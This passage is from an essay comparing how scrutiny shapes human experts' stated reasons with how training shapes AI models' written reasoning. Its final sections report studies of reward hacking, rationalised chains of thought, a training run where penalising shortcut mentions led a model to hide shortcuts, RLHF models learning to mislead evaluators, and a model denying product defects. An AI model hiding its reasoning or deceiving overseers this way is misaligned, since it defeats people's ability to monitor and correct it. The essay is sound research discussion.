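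Later, in *Defensive decision making*, Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021) measured the habit of deciding defensively with a questionnaire they developed, instead of a single question. They surveyed employees twice and report that employees are more likely to decide defensively when they fear for their jobs, and less likely when they feel safe taking risks in their team. They also cite the European Council, where EU leaders sometimes decide by consensus because a formal vote would make public who had opposed the majority.

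These surveys cover both what managers do and the reasons they act on, since a manager who reports a defensive decision is saying that she chose a worse option to protect herself. But she can report it only if she still knows which option was better. A manager who had come to believe that the safe choice was right would answer "none", so the surveys would miss the deepest change that accountability might cause.

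### Regulators who say the science decided

Regulators can also protect themselves by saying that the science left them no choice. Wagner (1995) argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* that American agencies do this when they set limits on toxic chemicals, exaggerating what science contributed "in order to avoid accountability for the underlying policy decisions" (quoted in Conrad, 2003, *The Reverse Science Charade*).

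For example, toxicologists might estimate that a solvent in drinking water will cause one extra cancer per million people at one concentration and ten per million at a higher one. They can't say whether preventing the other nine cases is worth the expense to water companies. If the regulator chooses the lower limit because she thinks the expense is worth it, she has made a policy choice that any voter could question. If she instead writes that the evidence shows only the lower concentration is safe, she appears to have made a technical finding, and American courts are especially reluctant to overrule agencies on technical questions.

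This reverses the pattern that Nguyen describes. The regulator has a reason the public could understand but conceals it behind a specialist one, because her audience defers to specialists. In both cases, the expert states the reason that the audience is least likely to challenge. Wagner's claim is about stated reasons, since the regulator may have chosen the same limit either way. Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, considers the argument well documented and correct in many cases, though chemical companies have an interest in showing that regulators hide behind science.

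The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American agencies to explain the rules they make, and courts can strike down arbitrary rules. Once courts began to enforce this more strictly, agencies compiled longer and longer records to defend themselves. Since the Reagan administration, they have also had to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. Supporters such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say cost-benefit analysis corrects errors of human judgement, while some critics say agencies use it to disguise decisions made on other grounds.

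Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested both requirements on nearly 8,000 American adults, who had to choose between policies. Before choosing, some wrote a few sentences explaining their view, some worked through a simple cost-benefit analysis, some did both and some did neither. Nobody had to follow the result of the analysis.

In the largest experiment, participants read about a highway programme that either their own party or the other one supported. Some did a cost-benefit analysis, in which they stated how much they would pay to shorten a journey by half an hour, multiplied that by the number of journeys and subtracted the cost of the programme. Their own party's backing raised support by 18.8 percentage points among people who had done the analysis and by 29.7 points among those who had not. Writing reasons made almost no difference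 to the effect of party backing. A loyal party member can always say that new roads create jobs or that they cost too much, much as a judge can find that an accident was or was not foreseeable. The analysis seemed to help just as much when people's sums made no sense, so turning their attention to costs and benefits may have mattered more than getting the right answer.

Written reasons worked better in another experiment, about a crop insurance scheme that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. People who didn't have to give reasons supported both versions about equally. Requiring reasons increased the effect of the number of jobs on support by about 10 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. A third experiment used the well-known finding that people take more risks when a choice is described as preventing deaths than when the same choice is described as saving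 lives. The two procedures together roughly halved this effect, from 26.8 to 12.9 points, but neither reduced it much alone.

Chen and Libgober assigned the party labels at random, so they could tell how much the labels influenced people's choices. The labels mattered less after the analysis. This is better evidence of a change in the reasons people act on than anything in the history of the Corps. It also suggests that a method that ignores a well-loved valley may still reduce the kind of favouritism Congress complained about. But the participants were ordinary citizens, and nobody was going to question them about their answers. Regulators who already know which rule they want, and expect opponents to attack it, might approach the calculations differently.

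### Investments that a court would call prudent

When a bank manages a trust, the beneficiaries can sue it for losing money carelessly. Under the "prudent man" laws that American states used to apply, courts judged each investment separately. Suppose a trustee puts $100 into an umbrella maker and $100 into an ice cream maker. In a wet year the umbrella shares gain $30 and the ice cream shares lose $20, and in a dry year the reverse happens. The trust makes $10 either way. But a beneficiary could ask a court to look only at the shares that lost money, and a judge with no training in finance might agree that they were reckless. The trustee would have been legally safer buying shares in an old company that paid a regular dividend, which courts tended to take as a sign of prudence.

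Del Guercio (1996), in *The distorting effect of the prudent-man laws on institutional equity investments*, compared investment managers who faced different degrees of legal risk. Bank managers favoured the kinds of shares that courts regarded as prudent, but managers of mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors, did not. This difference in what they bought may also reflect more cautious clients at the banks.

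Changes in the law help to separate these explanations. From the mid-1980s, states began to adopt a "prudent investor" rule, under which courts consider the portfolio as a whole. In *The Prudent Investor Rule and Trust Asset Allocation*, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2010) used banking data from 1986 to 1997 and found that, after the rule was adopted, trustees moved about 1.5 to 4.5 per cent of their portfolios from "safe" investments into shares. The rule accounted for roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the total increase in their shareholdings over the period. Cassella, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained by law* that the reform did not apply to other investors and reached different states at different times up to 2006. Researchers can therefore distinguish its effects from those of a rising stock market.

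Trustees bought more shares once they were less afraid of having to defend each one in court, so that fear had evidently been one of the reasons they acted on. This looks like limitation, since trustees who had come to see shares as imprudent would have had no reason to buy more. But the averages may hide some trustees who had come to see them that way. A trustee who kept to dividend-paying companies after the reform might have absorbed the courts' old standard, or might just have had a client who needed the income, and her portfolio would look the same either way.

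## How good are the grounds that experts cannot explain?

A trustee who buys dividend-paying shares to satisfy a court stops relying on her own intuition about which companies will do well. If that intuition is usually right, the beneficiaries lose money. If it is no better than chance, they lose nothing, and if it mostly leads her to companies run by people like herself, they may gain from her ignoring it.

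The same is true of any expert who replaces unexplained judgement with reasons the public can understand. Nguyen's argument shows how an audience might suppress such judgement, but not how good the judgement is. Researchers have to assess that by comparing the experts' judgements with what happened afterwards.

### How rules might turn into intuition

Nguyen takes the case for tacit skill from Hubert Dreyfus, who developed it with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates it with someone learning to drive. A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor names. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sound no list of features can capture. A competent driver has too much to attend to, so on a sharp bend he concentrates on his speed and works out whether to brake. A proficient driver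 feels that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it. An expert brakes without having to decide.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus once asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan can hardly have been calculating his moves, so strong play at that speed must depend largely on recognition. The experiment does not show that he would play without calculating if he had an hour. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) reply to a critic who says that a purely intuitive account of experts conflicts with the data.

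If the Dreyfus brothers are right, transparency could harm both experts and beginners. Nguyen concludes that it forces experts "to reason like beginners". It might also keep beginners from becoming experts, since Dreyfus holds that people who seek the safety of rules never get beyond competence. A junior doctor who is allowed from her first day to admit only babies with a listed sign has less reason to learn what a sick baby looks like.

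Selinger and Crease, in *Dreyfus on expertise* (2002), object that the account assumes experts shed their prejudices and hidden agendas during training. They say it explains how society can endanger experts but overlooks the danger that experts might pose to society. Suppose our paediatrician trained in a town where nearly all the babies were white. She judges illness partly by skin tone, so she may be slower to notice that a black baby is pale. She feels that she sees both babies' condition directly, so she can't tell from the experience itself that she sees one of them less well.

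Nguyen accepts this criticism and tries to combine it with Dreyfus's confidence in experts. The balance of skill and prejudice probably varies from job to job.

### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found few. They adopted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is only recognition. By this account, a nurse recognizes that an infant is gravely ill in much the way she would recognize that a friend is tired.

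Such recognition is reliable only if there are regular signs of what is coming and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and commanders see many fires. Shares are different, because if public information showed which company would do well, the price would already reflect it. The trustees who feared the courts therefore probably gave up little real insight into particular companies. The old laws more likely deprived beneficiaries of the benefit of a sensible overall mix of investments, which an economist can explain.

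Long-range political forecasting also fails the test. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study in which Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The forecasters in the later intelligence tournament had an easier task, because they predicted nearer events and soon learned the outcomes.

Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was giving them the disease by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

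Police officers and judges learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. An officer who searches a man learns whether he has a gun, but not whether the men he let walk past had one. A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1992 review in which court judges were among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly, along with stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and people who select staff. Livestock judges, test pilots and accountants were among those with real expertise.

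Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a firm and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think skill is uneven in this way in most professions, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where it ends.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he could tell. So the paediatrician's certainty about a baby is weak evidence by itself. How many sick babies she has seen, and how often she learned what happened to them, matters more.

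Some experts can explain more than they think. Klein and Kahneman describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first could not say how. Researchers took them back through specific incidents and drew out a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues went into a training programme for new nurses. The researchers had time and wanted to learn from the nurses. A hostile lawyer asking the same nurses to justify themselves might have got only a list of textbook signs.

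### When a formula does better

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than professionals on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, formulas did better in 63 of the 136 studies, professionals did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting college grades, suicide attempts and how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital.

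Much of the advantage that formulas have over experts comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used scores on 11 personality scales to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher estimated how much weight each clinician usually gave each scale, then applied those weights mechanically to new patients. These models nearly always beat the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians' case-by-case departures from their usual weights made them less accurate on balance, so any tacit skill behind those departures was too slight to make up for the inconsistency.

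That result is evidence against assuming that unexplained judgement is better than it looks. But the clinicians were working from a sheet of scores, and a formula could use everything on the sheet. The paediatrician's advantage, if she has one, lies in noticing something about the baby that a formula can't use until somebody records it.

Formulas have a smaller advantage in medical diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between such rules and doctors' judgement, covering 13 conditions. In 36, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases. The rule missed fewer in only two, and in those two it also wrongly classified more healthy people as ill. Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula needs many similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that will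 not soon change. An engineer choosing between a wall and a marsh may have none of these.

This research also doesn't support making experts give reasons. The winning formulas succeeded because statisticians had fitted them to results, but a reason can satisfy a lay audience without being tested against results. For example, Charity Navigator's rule about running costs was simple, explicit and easy to apply, but it made some charities less effective.

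### What a gut feeling is worth

Van den Bruel and colleagues measured the kind of judgement that the paediatrician relies on. They looked separately at the 3,369 Flemish children whose history and examination had suggested nothing serious, and counted how many went on to need hospital treatment for a serious infection:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor felt something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
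| Doctor had no such feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Before taking the feeling into account, one of these children had a 6 in 3,369 chance of serious infection, or about 1 in 560. Doctors had the feeling about 2 of the 6 ill children (33 per cent) and 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3 per cent), so it was about 25.5 times as common among the ill ones. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the original odds by it gives the new odds:

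6/3,363 × 25.5 = 0.0455

Odds of 0.0455 are a probability of 0.0455/1.0455, or about 1 in 23. The chance of serious infection therefore rose from 1 in 560 to about 1 in 23 when there was a gut feeling, and fell to about 1 in 830 when there was none.

So the feeling was very informative but still usually wrong. Whether a doctor should act on it depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing an infection is fifty times as bad as a needless night in hospital, admission is worthwhile whenever the chance of infection is above about 2 per cent, so a 4.3 per cent chance justifies it. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a less burdensome response, in which a doctor with a gut feeling examines the child fully, asks a more experienced colleague, and tells the parents exactly what to watch for.

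These figures rest on two children, and if the doctors had felt uneasy about only one of them, the probability would have been about half as high. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, which puts the chance of infection between about 1.4 and 13 per cent. At the bottom of that range, a night in hospital would no longer be justified. Doctors were also more likely to refer children who worried them, and hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have been missed. However, the feeling was about as informative among children whose first assessment was reassuring.

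The study fits Dreyfus's account badly in one respect, because experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their juniors'. Family doctors see few serious infections and may not hear what happened to the children they sent home, so Kahneman and Klein would not expect them to learn much. The signs and circumstances that the researchers recorded, including the parents' worry, explained only about a third of the variation in which children prompted a gut feeling. The rest could be skill that nobody has yet described, or just noise.

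Doctors did not always act on the feeling. Nine of the children with serious infections went home after the first visit, and in four of those cases the doctor had felt that something was wrong. The study does not report why these doctors did not act on it.

Later research gives less support to relying on gut feeling when treating children. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed children with coughs and other respiratory infections. Gut feeling predicted which of them would go into hospital, but it no longer did once the researchers accounted for wheezing and for skin drawing in around the ribs. A doctor who had to cite signs like these would therefore have judged those children's risk of admission almost as well.

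*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019) studied 162 feverish children in hospital emergency care, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. A gut feeling that something was wrong had a likelihood ratio of 3.1, which would raise the chance of infection from 28 to about 55 per cent. The researchers considered this of limited use, especially when the feeling came from a trainee, which is some evidence that experience helps. The doctors' sense that a child was fine was more informative. It is just as hard to explain, but audiences seldom ask a doctor to justify it unless something goes wrong.

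Gut feelings have also been studied in adults with possible cancer. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* combined four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times higher when a GP had recorded a gut feeling, though the studies varied widely. In a Spanish study of 155 GPs, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (2022), doctors felt alarmed in 22 per cent of consultations. They had felt alarmed when seeing 59 per cent of the patients who were found to have cancer within two months, so a lack of alarm did not rule out cancer.

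### Making a feeling count as a reason

Figures like these get round part of Nguyen's problem. Parents cannot judge what the paediatrician sees, but they can understand that among children who seemed well, about 1 in 23 had a serious infection when the doctor felt uneasy and 1 in 830 when she did not. How often such feelings are right is a reason the public can understand, even if the grounds for the feeling are not. Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that gut feeling should be "considered a valid argument for taking action".

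One explicit rule already includes a doctor's gut feeling. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a checklist that largely rules out serious infection if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child is not short of breath, has a temperature no higher than 39.5°C, and is not a toddler with diarrhoea. The rule catches 97 per cent of serious infections and correctly clears 87 per cent of the other children. A doctor who follows it can defend her decision in court without having to put her impression into words.

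The figures come from doctors who recorded their gut feelings for researchers and had nothing to gain by reporting one. If writing "gut feeling" were enough to justify any admission, doctors might start writing it for patients they wanted to admit for other reasons. It would then be a less reliable predictor, so a hospital would have to keep checking its accuracy.

### Good and bad judgement under scrutiny

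A duty to explain does the least harm when the expert's grounds are sound and easy to state. A doctor who refuses antibiotics to a patient with a cold can say why in a sentence. Having to explain takes her a little time, and may stop her from giving in to the patient when she is busy.

The neonatal nurses had sound grounds that they could not state. If their hospital had required them to cite a recognised sign before raising the alarm, some infants would have been treated later. With experts like these, it is safer to count how often their alarms are correct, provided there are enough cases, or to help them put their grounds into words, as the researchers did.

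Kahneman could not fully explain his impressions of officer candidates either, but those impressions were nearly worthless. If the army had ignored any impression he could not back with evidence, it would have lost almost nothing, and the candidates would have gained some protection from any prejudices that had shaped his impressions. An observer would have struggled to tell whether to trust Kahneman or the nurses, because they were all confident in judgments they could not fully explain.

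Scrutiny works worst when a bad judgement comes with a good explanation. A fund manager might recommend a chain of shops because its car parks are full and customers like its new range. Lay trustees can follow this reasoning, but other investors can see the same signs, and the share price already reflects them. Kahneman and Klein warn that weak but consistent evidence makes people overconfident, and that others then believe them more than they should. Asking this manager for his reasons would only give him another chance to persuade the trustees. To judge him, they would have to compare his past choices with the market over many years. If they judged by explanations, they might well keep him and dismiss a colleague who correctly told them that she could not predict share prices.

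## Do AI systems reason differently when their stated reasons are judged?

Trustees who keep a fund manager because he explains himself well are rewarding his explanations when they should reward his results. AI developers face a similar choice because they train models by scoring the models' output. They can score the answer, the explanation or both, and then measure how the model's written reasoning has changed.

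### How reward shapes what a model writes

A language model is a program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and a test, a person or another model scores each attempt. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes this as a set of pressures that make some of a model's traits more common.

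Suppose a model must write a program that sorts customers by age, and three tests determine its score. One attempt actually sorts the customers, while another just stores the right answers to the three tests. Both get full marks, so training makes both more likely. The second is *reward hacking*, which means earning the score without doing the task. The best models now rarely do this. In a benchmark covered by TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1 per cent, while models from several other companies were above 10 per cent.

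Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model takes in its own earlier words as it continues, so writing down the steps of a long sum can help it get the sum right. But some of the calculation that produces each word never appears in the text. Redwood Research asked models questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, and made them answer without writing any reasoning. To answer, the model has to work out that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, got 60 per cent of these two-step questions right and 34 per cent of three-step questions.

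A model can also justify an answer with reasoning that did not produce it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes models that, when asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, argued for "yes" both times. The rate of this rationalisation ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on. Someone who read only one of the two arguments might find it sound, as with the judge who could argue for or against the landlord.

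### Faithful reasoning and reasoning that a reader can use

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the answer. For a human expert, this would mean that the reason she stated was the reason she acted on. A behaviour is *monitorable* if a reader can detect it from the chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one property does not establish the other.

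Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful to its actual reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should presumably mention it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

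This test may be too strict. In July 2026 Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures. The same problem arises with the Chinese judges who left out the precedent, since some may have sincerely adopted its argument.

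How well a model's reasoning can be monitored depends on the reader as well as the text. Li and colleagues had models look for security flaws in computer code, then asked a jury of three other language models whether each analysis was correct. The jury had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but it agreed with human reviewers' verdicts on only 42 per cent of one model's analyses. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 per cent. Across the three models they tested, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as wrong. In one wrong analysis, a model claimed that hidden characters would make a program set aside too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the characters could not have that effect.

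That analysis may have been a faithful record of how the model went wrong. The jury could not judge the reasoning even with all the information it needed, much like a lay audience reading a technical report.

In a second study, Li and colleagues added hints that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answers. The monitor's success does not show that the reasoning was faithful, or even that it helped the monitor.

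### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to what the model wrote while it was thinking. The run was small and was not part of Argon or any other production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

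During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had got worse. Someone who read all the reasoning carefully could still have found most of the shortcuts.

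Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, but not that it made the model take more of them, since models often learn shortcuts when developers reward them for passing tests.

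Among human experts, this most resembles what Nguyen calls deception, because the stated reasons changed and the shortcuts continued. But the Chinese judges knew that they were not allowed to cite precedent, whereas the model's behavior doesn't require knowledge of the penalty or an intent to hide anything. Attempts that mentioned a shortcut scored worse than attempts that took one without mentioning it, so training made the second kind more common, much as a law school's goals can change when it replaces its dean.

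The New York police order had a better result because officers had to give a reason for every stop, and an officer without one had to invent it or let the person go. Google's model did not have to give a reason for its shortcuts, so it could avoid the penalty and keep the reward just by leaving out a few words.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) credits Kaufmann and colleagues with distinguishing whether a reward for reasoning and a reward for results are aligned, unrelated or in conflict. In Google's run they were in conflict, because the score rose when the model took the shortcut and fell when it wrote about it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" can lead it to hide its intentions without stopping most of the misbehaviour.

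Google's policy is to read its models' reasoning without rewarding or punishing it. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors but uses what they find to make its systems harder to exploit. For example, if a model writes that it has stored the answers to three tests, developers can write better tests. In Bovens's terms, this makes the reasoning transparent without making the model accountable for it.

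### Rewarding solutions that others can check

Judging a model's reasoning does not always make it less honest. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reward *legibility*, or how easily an overseer can follow and check reasoning. They compare their aim to that of courts, which publish written opinions so that people can trust the courts' decisions.

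When developers reward only results, a model's solutions can become difficult to follow. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only to get school maths problems right. It became very accurate, but its solutions were so unlike human ones that people with limited time found them hard to judge.

Their remedy uses two models from the same family. The smaller one, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger one, the *prover*, then writes new solutions in a randomly assigned role, either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it is rewarded for solutions that convince the verifier, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The verifier then trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, learns to spot the latest deceptive ones, and the cycle repeats.

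In the theoretical version, a helpful prover can never gain by being persuasive and wrong. Let *v* be how convinced the verifier is, from 0 to 1, and let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. The reward *r* must satisfy:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for every v₁ and v₂

The helpful prover therefore gets a higher reward for a correct solution that barely convinces the verifier (v₁ = 0.1) than for a wrong one that convinces it completely (v₂ = 1). Between two correct solutions, the more convincing one gets the higher reward, so the prover benefits from explaining well, but not at the expense of being right.

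As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover had trained only against a small model. The same training made the sneaky prover's mistakes subtler, and people got worse at judging its solutions.

Training for legibility also reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, though the gap narrowed in later rounds. The forecasters who were held accountable for their process in Chang and colleagues' tournament similarly lost accuracy.

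The people who checked the solutions had enough training to follow them but were short of time. Most adults can follow school maths if they have long enough, so the checkers were more like Nguyen's busy chief executive than like a legislator who can't assess a climate model. Kirchner and colleagues used the small verifier to represent a less capable reader, but they did not test people on mathematics beyond their understanding.

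This kind of legibility also does not require the stated reasoning to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. A solution to a maths problem is valid however the model found it, so a reader can ignore what happened inside the model. The paediatrician's note is different. The baby's breathing and feeding may not justify the admission on their own, so a court judging whether she was right needs to know that she acted on how the baby looked.

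### When approval is the reward

Kirchner and colleagues could make correctness a condition of reward because they already knew the answers to the problems. For many tasks, developers don't know the correct answers, so they ask people to rate the model's answers and reward the model for answers that people are likely to approve of. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

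*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human feedback can raise human approval without making answers more correct. The reward measured correctness imperfectly, so persuasive wrong answers could still score well, and the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. As in Google's run, this could happen without anyone intending it.

The researchers then tried a perfect reward, which the model earned only for a correct answer on reading questions and only for a program that passed every test on programming problems. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward gave the model no incentive to explain its answers well, and its unconvincing explanations often left evaluators unsure whether to accept the answer.

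Evaluators who judged the models by approval would therefore have undervalued the more accurate one. That model resembled the neonatal nurses who could not explain their alarms, while the model trained for approval was more like the fund manager with the full car parks. Kirchner and colleagues' reward avoids both problems as long as someone can tell which answers are correct.

A persuasive explanation can mislead an AI overseer too. Exame describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another OpenAI model's work in a simulated security exercise. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why the monitor got worse or said how many records the comparison covered. The reasoning may have included innocent explanations for suspicious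 actions. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed from the actions alone.

### Pressure to be brief

Developers also reward models for reaching the right answer in fewer words, regardless of what the reasoning contains, because long chains of thought are slow and expensive. This might make a model leave out steps that an overseer needs.

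In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on three fairly small models. They shortened the models' reasoning in three ways: cutting it off at a fixed limit, setting a target length for each problem, and rewarding the model for being briefer than in its other attempts.

They measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. For example, another language model sees the first model's answer and reasoning about one patient, then predicts its answer about a similar patient. Suppose it is right 60 per cent of the time without the reasoning and 74 per cent of the time with it. The reasoning has removed 14 of the 40 percentage points of error:

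(0.74 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.35

Before the training, the three models scored between 30 and 38 per cent on this measure. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In one of the worst cases, the method shortened the model's reasoning by about 70 per cent and cut its score from 38 to 21 per cent. Another method shortened a different model's reasoning by 65 per cent but raised its score from 30 to 33 per cent.

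Most of the loss came from models becoming less consistent, not from their explanations becoming shorter. Before training with a target length, the model Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic level of blood glucose and for only 1 per cent of the others, and glucose was the deciding factor in its stated reasoning. After that training, it predicted diabetes in 91 per cent of its answers about patients with diabetic levels, about half for borderline levels and a quarter for normal levels. A borderline level was still the main risk factor in its stated reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed from this, so even a much longer explanation would not have let a reader predict them.

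Training affected monitorability less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. In other tests, they gave the model information about what the user wanted to hear. A monitor that saw only the reasoning then had to detect whether this had influenced the answer. The models acknowledged such influences about as often as before, even when they wrote much less, though monitorability could fall when training shortened the reasoning very heavily.

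A model may need thousands of words to explain a difficult diagnosis, but it can acknowledge an influence in one sentence, so a limit on length leaves room for that acknowledgement. Google's run penalised exactly that kind of sentence, so the model could write at length and still leave out what mattered. A reward for brevity therefore seems less dangerous to honest reasoning than a penalty for particular admissions. However, these models had trained only on maths problems, and larger models might respond differently.

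### Where the comparison with people fails

People can usually choose what to leave out of a written explanation. An oncologist who doesn't want to frighten a patient can leave out the words "possible lymphoma". Many models are bad at leaving things out of their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models, for example, to reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most of the models followed such instructions less than 10 per cent of the time, but followed similar instructions about their final answers 38 to 69 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 broke a ban on the word "XOR", wrote that this was a mistake, and then used the word four more times.

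Models differ in how well they can control their reasoning, and Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's control is unusually strong. But training can gradually remove words that a model would struggle to leave out on request, so weak control is little protection against a badly designed reward.

Researchers can test a model on the same case repeatedly, with no memory of earlier trials. A good test of whether scrutiny changes the paediatrician's reasons would show her the same babies twice, once when she expected questions and once when she did not, but she would remember them. Liu and colleagues had to give each precedent to different judges. They could have given all three to the same model hundreds of times. Repeated trials make it much easier to find out which considerations a model acts on, regardless of the reasons it states.

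Researchers can also identify and alter patterns of activity inside a model. Li and colleagues found a pattern associated with identifying a security flaw, then replaced it with its average value. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same to randomly chosen patterns. The pattern therefore probably had some influence on the verdict, but it was far from a full explanation of the model's reasons. In the study of authority hints, seven methods failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers.

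Developers can also try to reverse the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects and to reason about this in ways that were hard to detect. After further training, it denied defects in 24.5 per cent of test cases, and a monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the remaining deceptions. Tetlock's participants returned towards their own views once their audience had gone. A model can return to an earlier view only if some trace of it survived the training, so developers may have to retrain the model to reason openly.

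*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same internal calculations as the assistant that talks to users, but it answers questions about the assistant's behaviour in the third person. Training rewarded it for answers that matched what the assistant did, not for being helpful or likeable.

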